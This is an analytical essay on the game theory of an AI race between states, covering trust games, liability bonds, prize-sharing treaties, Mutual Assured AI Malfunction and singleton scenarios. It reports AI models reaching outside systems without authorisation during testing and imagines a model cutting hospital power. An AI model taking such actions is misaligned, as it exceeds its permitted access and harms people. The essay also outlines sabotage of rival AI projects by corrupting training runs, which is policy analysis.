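This is a trust game. Tan's argument holds in the right-hand column, where A does better by deploying, whatever the size of *D*. In the left-hand column, A does better by waiting because of *D*. A should wait if it is at least 18% confident that B will too. If *D* is 500, that threshold falls below 2%, so in this version a worse catastrophe is a much stronger deterrent.

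The game changes if AI becomes more valuable, as Tan expects. Once the prize passes 13.75, a state that deploys alone makes a net gain, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. It remains one until the prize reaches 26.25, where the two states' combined gains from deployment cover their combined losses. Trust can therefore keep both states from deploying inside the suicide region, but above it they would need more than trust.

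This is why Tan and the models of entry reach opposite conclusions. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, the shared loss affects a side's choice only if its rival holds back, so mutual restraint can be stable. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, restraint reduces the risk of catastrophe even if the rival races, because the careful state may still win. When the sides are evenly matched, pausing while the other races cuts that risk from 15% to about 10%.

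Shared danger can deter in a race that is already under way, too. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily, and the risk of disaster depends on how far the more advanced firm has got ahead of it, so a leader that pauses reduces the danger, at least until its rival catches up. Let *g* be the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed, α the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. The outcome depends on the hazard, which is the rate at which racing brings on disaster:

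- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not.
- Between that value and (1 − *g*)α, both racing and restraint are equilibria.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, restraint is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The first is lower because firms that slow down together each face less competition, whereas a firm that slows down alone gives up its own growth while its rival competes as hard as before.

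Tan's outcome can return when players are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, or doubt that it ever will. An earlier model, in Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), has two firms that can each stop permanently. The danger ends once both have stopped. When the risk is high, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does. If each sees immediately when the other stops, and both know that both are rational, they stop in time. If news of a stop travels too slowly, racing until disaster is also an equilibrium. Racing can be the only equilibrium if each firm thinks its rival is probably the kind that never stops.

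Fudenberg and Koh recount that Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would probably support a pause if every competitor joined it. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, agreed but added that an agreement would be very hard to enforce. These are the preferences of players in a trust game, but the two executives' public statements are weak evidence of what their companies or governments would do.

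### Charging the leader or sharing the prize

Tan thinks voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they don't change the payoffs, and proposes two ways to change them. One is a private liability, a penalty that falls only on the state that deploys an unsafe system. Because the follower doesn't bear it, it doesn't cancel out. With a liability of *D*ₚ and no sharing of the prize, the threshold for deploying becomes [*I* + (1 − π)*D*ₚ]/π. Tan shows that setting *D*ₚ at 2*D* makes the leader behave as if it cared about both states' losses equally. In the example, that liability is 100 and raises the threshold to 26.25.

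Nobody could collect such a debt after the end of the world, so Tan wants the money up front, in an escrow account or a catastrophe bond. A state would forfeit it by deploying without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing went wrong. Tan concedes that no government could post twice the cost of global ruin, and offers the rule as a guide to direction, with more practical use against disasters that people would survive. The deposit could be smaller, however. Under Tan's equation, the leader pays only when the AI fails, which is 20% of the time in the example, but a leader that deployed without a certificate would be certain to lose the deposit. A sure loss of 20, which is still twenty times the cost of deploying, deters as well as a 20% chance of losing 100.

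The other remedy is to raise *S*, the loser's share, through a treaty that divides the gains from AGI after someone has built it. If both sides get half, being first brings no advantage. In the example, raising the threshold to 26.25 takes a loser's share of about 48%. Smaller shares work poorly. A quarter of the prize raises the threshold only from 1.25 to 2.5. It also leaves less for the leader, which raises the leader's break-even point to about 18.3, so the suicide region is wider than with no sharing. With an equal split, each state would prefer to wait for the other to pay for deployment, even when the system is safe. Tan accepts this drawback because a delay would do far less harm than a catastrophe.

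*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives some support for concentrating on the prize for coming first. It models three companies moving from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field. They take 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe if they race, compared with 69 months and a risk of about 4% under a common speed rule. Going faster makes a company's own system riskier, and each company takes into account its own share of the added harm but ignores the two thirds that falls on the others. In the model, removing the contest for first place closes more than 90% of the gap in risk, even if the companies still ignore the harm to others.

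That figure somewhat overstates the remedy's effect, because the contest accounts for less if Gan corrects the neglect first. The average over the two orders is 65%. With a risk of 25% at full speed, the corresponding figures are 69% and 44%. Gan also chooses the strength of the contest's pull so that the companies race as fast as the scenario requires, and part of the contest's importance results from that choice.

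Gan's model also suggests a way to share the prize without anyone having to pay. If every company published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Plan A's requirement that companies publish their research rests on a similar idea. In practice, companies would publish late and withhold some findings, and foreign rivals would read whatever they published.

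### Who would enforce it

Inside one country, a regulator can hold a company's deposit and a government can tax its profits. Between states, neither remedy has an obvious enforcer. The custodian of an escrow account would have to refuse to return the money to a government that had just deployed the most powerful technology in the world. Sharing the prize is harder still, because the winner has to hand over a share after it has won. If *S* is near 0 because the winner can overpower everyone else, nobody can make it hand over half. The promise to share is not subgame perfect, because the winner would have no reason to keep it after winning. A treaty could more easily divide a modest prize, but states would also have less reason to race for one.

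Enforcement therefore has to come before anyone wins. *The Closing Window* (2026) reasonably argues that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI projects would probably also be worried enough to punish violators. But they would also need to detect violations in time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), an analysis of restraint between the United States and China, concludes that a deal holds only while each country has time to respond to a secret advance by the other. Enforcement also gets harder as dangerous AI needs less computing power, so Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, propose estimating the level of computing power at which each policy stops working.

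Tan expects inspections to help at first and then to become dangerous. As long as inspectors can confirm that a rival is years from deployment, the leader has time to be careful. But a state that learns its rival is about to deploy may rush out its own unfinished system. Tan therefore wants to combine inspections with prize-sharing, which again raises the problem of making the winner share.

### Would a smaller disaster stop the race?

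Tan expects a limited disaster, or "warning shot", to change little, though many people hope one would frighten governments into cooperating. Tan's examples include a trading system that sets off a financial crash, and a model that cuts power to hospitals to balance the electricity grid. Such events would raise each state's estimate of *D*, but *D* cancels out. A state that blamed the accident on its rival's carelessness might even hurry, because of the saviour premium.

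A disaster could also teach states that AI is more likely to fail than they thought. If their estimate of π fell from 0.8 to 0.4, the threshold for deploying would rise only from 1.25 to 2.5, while the break-even point would rise from 13.75 to 77.5. On Tan's reasoning, they would still deploy for most of the same prizes as before, even though they knew it was a much worse bet.

For Tan to be wrong, the disaster would have to change what each state expects the other to do. The trust game above requires only 18% confidence, and an accident that both governments witnessed, and saw each other take seriously, might well give them that much. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario in which governments shut down a dangerous AI system and delete every copy. The United States and China, each still afraid that the other will keep racing, then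 agree to limit the size of new training runs. Tan also allows that a disaster could be severe enough to make governments impose liability or share the prize.

Events in 2026 offer a small test of whether shared danger deters a race. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during testing. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that in four of the cases Anthropic's models had entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. On 29 September the three companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with Google, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, outside auditors and oversight by an independent board committee, but it creates no new legal requirements. According to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution"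 crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), President Trump described it as "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing".

This fits Tan's prediction but is weak evidence for it, because the incidents were far smaller than the disasters Tan has in mind. The companies were also concerned about the danger. Three weeks before the signing, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described executives and researchers who felt unable to slow down safely on their own and were urging governments and rivals to impose restraint on everyone. The accord didn't do that. Gan points out that it has no penalties and no limit on speed, so although its audits may make the systems safer, each company still gains as much as before by going faster.

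## Threats to sabotage a rival's AI project

A treaty or a forfeitable deposit needs someone to enforce it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think the great powers could do without an enforcer, because each can threaten to sabotage any rival project that comes close to superintelligence. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction (MAD). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was running the data company Scale AI when they published the proposal in March. Debate since then has mostly been about whether such threats would prevent a crisis or start one.

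### The ladder of sabotage

Suppose one state is about to build superintelligence. If it keeps control, it may be able to dominate everyone else, and if it loses control, everyone is in danger. Its rivals' survival is at stake either way, so Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to disable the project rather than wait. A state that foresees this has little reason to start, and if every capable state reasons the same way, they all hold back.

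The mildest step a state can take against a rival's AI project is espionage, to learn what the rival is building and where. The next is covert sabotage, in which hackers or recruited insiders corrupt the training of a model so that it turns out worse than its makers expected. If that fails, the state can attack openly over computer networks, for example by shutting down a data centre's cooling or power supply. The next step is a physical attack on the data centre, and the last is to threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary.

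The main trigger for sabotage is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research that produces the next generation of AI. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that research at machine speed could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one, and would leave people with very little oversight of what the machines were designing. Research in which AI only assists people would stay below the threshold.

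Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to think of sabotage on their own, so most of their recommendations are about keeping it orderly. They want rivals to tell each other which projects they would attack and how, build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill few people, and eventually accept inspections. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, object that this mixes a prediction about what states will do with advice about what they should do, and they doubt the prediction after testing it.

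### What the threat has to achieve

In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, each side gets 3 if both hold back, and a lone racer gets 4. Suppose the other side can now respond. State A decides whether to race, and if it does, state B decides whether to sabotage the project.

| | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3 | 3 |
| A races and B tolerates it | 4 | 0 |
| A races and B's sabotage works | 3 − *L* | 3 − *r* |
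| A races and B's sabotage fails | 4 | −*r* |

Here *L* is what A loses if B wrecks A's project, compared with never having started it, and *r* is what B loses by carrying out the sabotage, including from any retaliation.

B's threat is credible if B would want to carry it out. Tolerating the project leaves B with 0, while sabotage brings it 3*w* − *r* on average, where *w* is the chance that sabotage works and *r* is B's loss from attempting it. At *w* = 0.5, B will act if *r* is below 1.5. To deter A, the threat must also make racing worth less than 3. Racing is worth 4 − (1 + *L*)*f*, where *f* is the chance that B detects and stops the project in time, so *f* must be greater than 1/(1 + *L*). This threshold is one half at *L* = 1 and one third at *L* = 2.

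If both conditions hold for both sides, mutual restraint is a subgame perfect equilibrium, because each side would carry out its threat. This requires that each side can see the other's progress, that both know which step would trigger an attack, that sabotage works, and that the victim's retaliation stays limited.

As quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, three RAND political scientists, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, objected that halting a project is about as bad for a state as suffering a MAIM attack, since it loses the programme either way. In the table, this means *L* = 0, so racing is worth at least 3 however good B's spies and saboteurs are, and a state loses nothing by racing instead of halting.

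Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a state determined to race. Such a state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project and might switch to less dangerous research methods. If it fortified itself and ignored every warning, its rivals would at least know its intentions. This claim is weaker than the original, because a threat that only burdens a racer doesn't produce mutual restraint. But *L* = 0 is too pessimistic for the upper rungs of the ladder, since a state that loses billions of dollars' worth of chips in an attack could have used them for ordinary AI if it had held back. The objection is much stronger on the lower rungs, where the damage may be one spoiled training run, so the forms of sabotage least likely to start a war also deter least.

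### Seeing the threshold

Wildeford and Delaney point out that AI development has no event as unmistakable as a nuclear launch. A state could approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. It could also hide data centres or spread a project across many sites. Even if it worked in the open, outsiders might be unable to judge how dangerous its systems were.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that data centres for frontier AI are too large and too hot to put underground easily, and that security at most AI companies is lax enough for a capable intelligence service to get in. They also think a threat can deter without a precise threshold. For example, American generals have indicated that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on infrastructure. They have never specified how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has tested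 the threat by taking down the power grid.

The power grid example doesn't quite fit, because ambiguity about where the line is works best against someone who is deliberately approaching it. A government knows when it has attacked a power grid, but a company that hands its research over to AI one task at a time may cross a vague line without noticing, and its own government may know even less.

David Abecassis, another critic, argues that a recursion could take only days or weeks, which would leave rivals no chance to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections of months to years, and suggest that states could use inspections to enforce an earlier threshold if those projections prove wrong. An earlier threshold would allow more time, but it would also forbid more harmless research, which would make it harder to agree on.

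### Carrying out the threat

Wildeford and Delaney doubt the threat of sabotage mainly because the United States might retaliate. In 2018 the American government declared that it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. China's leaders might therefore prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, and if the American government knows this, the threat fails. If neither government is sure that the other will back down, the confrontation resembles a game of chicken.

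The RAND critics also argue that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, an argument Mazarr repeats in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Hendrycks and Khoja think a state could do enough damage by less drastic means, because the supply chains for advanced chips are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. That comparison is of little help with the most important case, the United States and China, because both could retaliate with nuclear weapons and Iran could not.

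Covert sabotage is a more credible threat than a missile strike. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks there must be some threshold below which an attack has little or no chance of provoking a nuclear response, although neither side can be certain where it is. He adds that if an attack has almost no downside, a state has little reason not to try it, even when it will probably fail. In the table, when *r* is 0.1, B gains from sabotage that has only a 4% chance of working.

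Wildeford and Delaney also object to MAIM because victims might not know who attacked them, whereas nuclear deterrence depends on knowing whom to retaliate against. Hendrycks and Khoja reply, correctly, that MAIM is meant to stop a project and does not depend on retaliation. Anonymity even makes the threat more credible, since A can't punish an attacker it can't identify. But Hendrycks and Khoja also want early attacks to warn a state that it has crossed a line, and deniable sabotage can hardly send a clear warning. An engineer who finds a corrupted training run may blame a software fault, and a government that suspects sabotage may not know whose line it crossed.

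### Why a state might strike early

So far B has waited until A reached the threshold. A much older argument about war suggests that B might not wait. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked in 1995 why states fight when both could save the cost of fighting by agreeing on a division in advance. One of the answers was that a state whose power is growing can't commit itself to honouring the agreement later. (This is the James Fearon who doubts that AI could undo nuclear deterrence.)

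Suppose two states are dividing benefits, such as trade and influence, worth a total of 1 in every period, and each values a benefit one period later at 90% of its value now. The whole stream is then worth 10. If they fight, the winner takes all of it from then on, and each side loses 1 from the fighting. B, the declining state, has a 0.5 chance of winning today, so war today is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 to B.

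A expects an AI breakthrough that will cut B's chance of winning a war to 0.05 from the next period on. War would then have negative value for B, so B would have to accept whatever A left it, and A would have no reason to leave it anything. The most A can credibly offer B for peace is everything in the present period, which is worth 1. Attacking now is worth 4 to B, so B attacks.

Both states would do better by sharing the benefits equally forever, since each would get 5 instead of the 4 it expects from war. But A can't prove that it will keep sharing once B can no longer fight for its half.

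The outcome changes if B loses less of its power. If B's chance of winning in the next period is *q*, war then will be worth 10*q* − 1 to B, and A will have to leave B that much. Peace today is therefore worth up to 1 + 0.9 × (10*q* − 1) to B. This equals 4, the value to B of attacking now, when *q* is about 0.43. If B expects its chance to fall below that, it attacks now.

If B's chance of winning instead falls by five percentage points per period, war in the next period will be worth 3.5 to B, or 3.15 today. B can also receive up to 1 in the present period, so peace can be worth up to 4.15. B therefore accepts peace and has no reason to attack in any later period. After nine periods, its chance of winning has fallen to 0.05, as before, but without a war.

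The two cases differ only in the speed of the change. Neither state is more hostile in the first case, and neither misjudges the other's strength or intentions. In Fearon's account, B fears the peace it will have to accept when A is stronger, even if it does not fear an attack.

Powell (2006) generalised the result: bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more in one period than the states save by not fighting. In the example, each state can secure 4 out of 10 by going to war, so peace saves 2. The breakthrough raises what A can secure in the next period to 8.5, which is worth 7.65 today. That is an increase of 3.65, more than peace saves. By Powell's condition, peace is possible as long as B's later chance of winning stays above about 0.23. Fearon's figure is higher because the stronger state in that model makes all the demands and keeps everything that peace saves, whereas the declining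 state makes the offers in Powell's. An institution that improved the weaker side's bargaining position could therefore preserve peace even when power shifts faster.

Raising the cost of war from 1 to 3 lowers the threshold in Fearon's model only from 0.43 to 0.41, because a costlier war also weakens B's bargaining position later. Once the cost reaches 4, though, war is worth no more to B than the single period's benefits that A can always offer, so B never needs to attack. Fear of nuclear war could easily make the cost that high. A state that can use low-cost, deniable sabotage doesn't face that cost, so it has a reason to act early even where it would never go to war.

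*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence, since a state with a decisive strategic advantage could break any promise, including one to share the gains. The essay also discusses Fearon's other main cause of war, private information. Satellites can show how large a data centre is but not which algorithms it runs, so two governments may disagree about how fast power is shifting.

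There are several reasons to think the shift would be slower than in the example. Wildeford and Delaney note that China could stay close to the United States by stealing its models. Mueller suggests that China may be content to follow because it expects to be better at using the technology, in which case it would want to copy American research, not destroy it. Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that nuclear weapons have changed great-power conflict from a contest of strength into one that the side willing to run the greater risk can win. North Korea has about 2% of China's population, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. If such weapons will protect a state that falls behind in AI just as well, that state has little reason to attack before it falls behind.

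History offers some support for the mechanism, although it rarely works alone. German leaders in 1914 feared the growth of Russian power, which made them more willing to risk war. Fearon doubts that this fear was enough to cause a war, since German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

A rising state can also protect itself by giving away some of its new power. European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains, which reduced the rivals' incentive to attack. A state that is ahead in AI could similarly share research or computing power with a declining rival before the rival became desperate. It would have to share enough, and early enough, to keep the rival's prospects above the threshold.

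### When sabotage becomes routine

Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state attacks a rival only if the rival has passed a certain threshold. Root models the United States and China in a prisoner's dilemma without that restriction. In this model, each country does better by sabotaging the other, even though mutual cooperation would bring the highest economic growth.

For example, suppose both states start with a payoff of 3. Sabotage lowers the target's payoff by 2 and the saboteur's by 0.5, but it also improves the saboteur's competitive position by 1. Each state then gains 0.5 by sabotaging the other, even if the other is behaving well. If both do it, each ends up with 1.5 instead of 3. Restraint under MAIM depends on sabotage being worthwhile only against a dangerous project, which the technology doesn't guarantee. A government with access to its rival's data centres may be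 tempted to use it for commercial advantage.

Repetition, pre-emptive strikes and the prospect of "wonder weapons" from an AI breakthrough all make the competition in Root's models worse. The prospect of wonder weapons does so by raising the reward for getting ahead. The effect of repetition is surprising. In the example, a state that sabotages first gains 0.5 once but loses 1.5 in every later round if the victim responds in kind, so a 25% chance of another round should be enough to deter it. But that assumes the victim recognises sabotage and that each round starts afresh. In a race for AGI, a state that slows its rival in one round begins the next one ahead, which may be why repetition does not bring the usual benefit.

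In Root's last model, accumulating risks offer a way out. They include the spread of dangerous systems to others, so the two countries might at least cooperate on non-proliferation. As with racing, a shared danger can turn mutual sabotage into a trust game. In the example, it would be enough if the danger lowered each side's payoff by 1 after any sabotage, since attacking a peaceful rival would then bring 2.5, while leaving it alone would bring 3. Two states that had already started sabotaging each other might still be unable to stop.

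### How stable would it be?

Under favourable but not absurd assumptions, MAIM can pass the minimum test that no state gains by leaving on its own. If B has a 90% chance of noticing A's project and a 70% chance of stopping it once noticed, the overall chance that B stops it, *f*, is 0.63. That is enough to deter A when *L* is 1, and B would carry out its threat if doing so lost it less than 2.1.

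The arrangement is much weaker against mistakes. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr warned that each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, and that the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". The table shows why. Suppose B thinks there is a chance *b* that A has secretly started to race. If B sabotages A, it gains 3*wb* on average and loses *r*. With *w* and *r* both at 0.5, B should act once it is more than a third sure. If *r* is only 0.1, a suspicion of 7% is enough. Means of sabotage that work well at little loss to B make its threat credible, but they also make it rational for B to attack on flimsy evidence.

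Hendrycks and Khoja respond that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, and that MAIM's escalation ladders and inspections would reduce the danger. They are right that governments could panic even without MAIM. But under the proposal, states would also prepare the means of sabotage and treat its use as legitimate, which lowers *r*. Whether MAIM helps overall depends on states adopting inspections along with the threats. Hendrycks and Khoja allow for a minimal version without a new treaty, and the hair-trigger objection applies most strongly to that version.

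Joint departures from MAIM get less attention in this debate than unilateral ones. Two leading states could agree to stop threatening each other and build superintelligence together, leaving other states with a single, better-defended project to sabotage. If both partners gained and neither could cheat the other, MAIM would not be stable against such a deal. Hendrycks and Khoja worry that states with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if they lost hope of disrupting or stealing a rival's best models. A joint project would give them more reason to lose that hope. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that all the powers will instead move together from threats to verified limits, which would end MAIM by making it unnecessary.

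RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* models states that first choose how closely to oversee their own AI industries, then repeatedly choose whether to comply with a restraint agreement, race openly or cheat in secret. As in the repeated game described earlier, the threat of punishment weakens as AGI approaches. Sabotage, the threat behind MAIM, has an advantage over other punishments because it stops the cheating directly. But its success depends on AI projects staying large, visible and fragile. If states learn to train dangerous systems with less computing power, or in better-protected sites, *w* and *f* both fall. Hendrycks and Khoja expect MAIM to last only for some years, until states can move to an arrangement that is easier to verify.

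The threat of sabotage works worst in a crisis. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* gives illustrative payoffs for a nuclear standoff: 0 for each side if both refrain, −2 for a side that strikes alone and suffers retaliation, −4 for each side if both strike, and −5 for a side that holds back while the other strikes. With these payoffs, a side should refrain if it sees at least a one-in-three chance that the other will too. If deniable sabotage changes the payoff for striking alone from −2 to −0.2, that threshold rises to 83%.

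Fearon's 1995 article gives a reason to doubt that states would fight over this alone, because two governments that both prefer peace should be able to tell each other so. But Fearon also shows that no peaceful division can hold if striking first improves a side's chance of winning by more than the share of the prize that the two sides together would lose by fighting. If both sides would lose little in a conflict fought by sabotage, even a modest first-strike advantage could rule out a peaceful division. Mazarr points out that a side that can finish its superintelligence before an attack arrives may also be able to prevent the attack altogether, which gives that side a reason to hurry and its rival a reason to strike sooner.

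### Surviving the race instead

MAIM keeps AI projects vulnerable to sabotage so that their owners act with restraint. Other RAND researchers, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), recommend the opposite in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to make its AI industry hard to disrupt and to develop defences against whatever AI-enabled weapons a rival produces. Their priority is to avoid a disaster during the AI race, in particular a war with China, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

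The name comes from nuclear strategy, where a force that could survive an attack did not have to respond at once. In a RAND podcast (2026), Frelinger and Mueller compare the present with the 1950s, when each superpower feared a surprise attack. By the late 1960s both had weapons that could survive one, so a leader in a crisis could wait. Mazarr makes the same comparison but objects that the nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to disarm the other by striking first, while MAIM depends on both sides being able to disable each other's AI projects that way.

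Resilience lowers *w* in the earlier table. If sabotage has only a 10% chance of working, B gains from it only if the cost is below 0.3, and B needs much stronger evidence before it acts. But once the threat no longer works, it no longer restrains A. Hendrycks and Khoja object to a heavily fortified race for this reason, and expect such a race to end in panic.

Frelinger and Mueller propose making it less dangerous to fall behind. Suppose that good defences raise B's payoff from tolerating A's project from 0 to 2. Successful sabotage would then gain B only 1, and even at *w* = 0.5 it wouldn't be worth a cost above 0.5. In Fearon's model, defences also remove the motive for attack if they keep the declining state's later chance of winning above 0.43. This approach is more attractive than threatening the rival, provided that the defences work against weapons designed by a more capable AI. If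 they don't, nothing in the strategy stops the leader from taking over.

Mazarr's version, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, adds formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects. Mazarr concedes that such promises would be weak on their own. The proposal relies more on a judgement that superintelligence will arrive gradually, and in some fields long before others, so that no single moment offers total dominance. Mazarr sees some evidence that governments agree, because American officials assume they can stay ahead and Chinese experts mostly describe a long competition over putting AI to use. If that is right, the shift in power resembles the decline of five points per period, which never gave B a reason to attack. If AI research accelerates sharply once machines do all of it, the situation is closer to the sudden fall to 0.05, and reassurance won't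 help much.

Mueller notes that defences are expensive, that their owner pays for most of them in advance, and that protecting some weak points may be useless if an attacker can choose the others. Moving to a resilient system would also take years. During that time, a rival that can sabotage American projects but expects to lose that ability soon would, like Fearon's declining state, have a reason to act while it can. Building the defences slowly, or helping the rival protect its own projects at the same pace, would reduce that incentive.

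*A U.S. Strategy to Secure Geopolitical Advantage* (Chessen, 2026) lists deterrence as one of seven basic strategies for the approach to superintelligence, each of which depends on assumptions that nobody can yet settle. Chessen warns that committing to any of them too early or too late closes off the others. But the choice between MAIM and Rideout is hard to put off for long, because once a state fortifies a data centre, its rival can no longer credibly threaten it.

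## One controller gains lasting power

If neither a treaty nor sabotage stops the leading project, its controller may become able to overrule everyone else. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy, and it effectively controls matters such as taxation and territory. The most direct route to a singleton is a decisive strategic advantage.

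A singleton need not be a tyranny. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic and a friendly superintelligent machine that enforces a few background rules and otherwise goes almost unnoticed. Any singleton could end arms races, because it would have no rivals. But the world would lose some of its protection against bad government. Today a badly run state may fall behind its neighbours, lose people to emigration or learn from a more successful society. A singleton would have no outside society to compete with, lose people to or learn from. Bostrom still thinks it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form one.

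Once a singleton exists, it is an equilibrium, but only in a weak sense. Suppose an outsider's payoff is 0.1 for submitting, 1 for overthrowing the ruler and −1 for trying and failing. Resisting is better than submitting only if its chance of success is above 55%. Against a ruler with a decisive strategic advantage, that chance is close to 0, so every outsider does best by submitting, and the ruler has no reason to step down. This is a Nash equilibrium, but it would still be one if the ruler gave outsiders nothing or nearly everything.

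Outsiders might also act together. If a lone rebel always fails but a general revolt would succeed, the outsiders are in a trust game, and the ruler is safe only while they doubt each other. A ruler with a decisive strategic advantage is more secure, since that ruler could defeat all of them at once.

### Would anyone get that far ahead?

The case for expecting such an advantage depends mostly on speed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of AI experts. More than half saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. At ten times the present speed, a state six months behind would lack technology that now takes five years to develop. The leader could then use its superior technology to stop others from catching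 up, as Bostrom points out.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that any single step in AI would be enough to give one controller lasting power. If AI advanced through numbered levels of capability, a state at level 30 might easily overpower one at level 15 but be unable to overpower one at level 29. The advantage depends on the size of the lead, and big leads are hard to keep. Pushing the frontier forward may take ever more computing power and data, while a follower can train its own model on the leader's outputs or steal the leader's model. In 2025, most AI companies were thought to be at level two or three on a five-level security scale, on which only level five would stop a determined attack by a well-resourced state.

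Stealing a rival's best AI model narrows the gap in quality but not in the number of copies each side can run. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* reports that the United States had about 75% of the world's AI computing-cluster performance in May 2025 and China had about 15%. With those shares, if China stole the best American model, it could run about one copy for every five in the United States. Whether five copies beat one depends on the contest. Five would probably get through far more research, but they might not find a submarine that one copy was helping to hide.

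Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent their doubts by cutting the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3. Their other payoffs match the table at the start, so *t* is exactly 3. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant choice, but at *t* = 3 a player should still race unless the other side is certain to pause. They say that only the order of the payoffs matters, but racing alone now ties with pausing together, and their conclusion depends heavily on that tie.

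*Superpowers and AGI*, a 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, examines how AGI might shift power between the United States and China. It argues that building AGI would not automatically bring a state geopolitical dominance, because the state must also convert AGI into wealth and power at an acceptable cost. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon gives the example of an AI with a brilliant design for a drone swarm. Someone would still have to build the factories, and people who disagree would have to make thousands of decisions about how the armed forces use the swarm. These steps would give rivals time to respond, but they would go faster if AI and robots also ran the factories and did the fighting.

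### What nuclear weapons still prevent

A country that is behind in everything else may still have nuclear weapons. If an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each of 300 warheads, three survive on average, and the chance that none survives is only about 5%. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, considers more exotic attacks, such as tiny drones that jam missile launchers with small explosions, and says these could still leave dozens of warheads usable.

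The 5% figure assumes that each warhead survives or fails independently. A cyberattack that disabled the whole command system would break that assumption, so Fearon recommends isolating such systems much more thoroughly from outside networks. A worried state could also put missile submarines in a large inland lake, out of reach of an enemy's submarine hunters, or hide small bombs in the attacker's country in advance. A perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb smuggled in along drug routes. Fearon sees only one sure way around these measures, mind control on a vast scale, and considers it fanciful.

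Nuclear deterrence covers only what a state would risk nuclear war to protect. Fearon accepts that AI could help its first users to seize marginal territory, and states without nuclear weapons or a nuclear ally have no such protection. So a runaway leader might dominate the world economy and most of the world's governments while a few nuclear powers remained independent. That would be an extraordinary concentration of power, but not a singleton. Bostrom would not count even a world government as a singleton if independent space colonies existed within reach of Earth, so an independent North Korea would also rule one out.

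Fearon's argument is most convincing against a quick conquest. It is weaker against a leader that can wait decades and use that time to buy off the holdout countries or help friendlier governments take power there.

### Is the winner one player?

If one country develops superintelligent AI first, people within it will still disagree about how to use it. Segal notes that private investment in American AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while the federal government spent about $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. Companies therefore hold most of the expertise, while the government holds most of the legal and military power. From late 2025 into 2026, the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic clashed over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk while American forces were still using its Claude model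 in operations in Iran.

Suppose three insiders, A, B and C, control the winning project. They might be a president, a chief executive and a general. Any two of them can decide how to divide a prize worth 1 among the three.

| Current shares of A, B and C | Who can overturn it | New shares |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | A and B | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| 1/2, 1/2, 0 | A and C | 0.6, 0, 0.4 |
| 0.6, 0, 0.4 | B and C | 0, 1/2, 1/2 |

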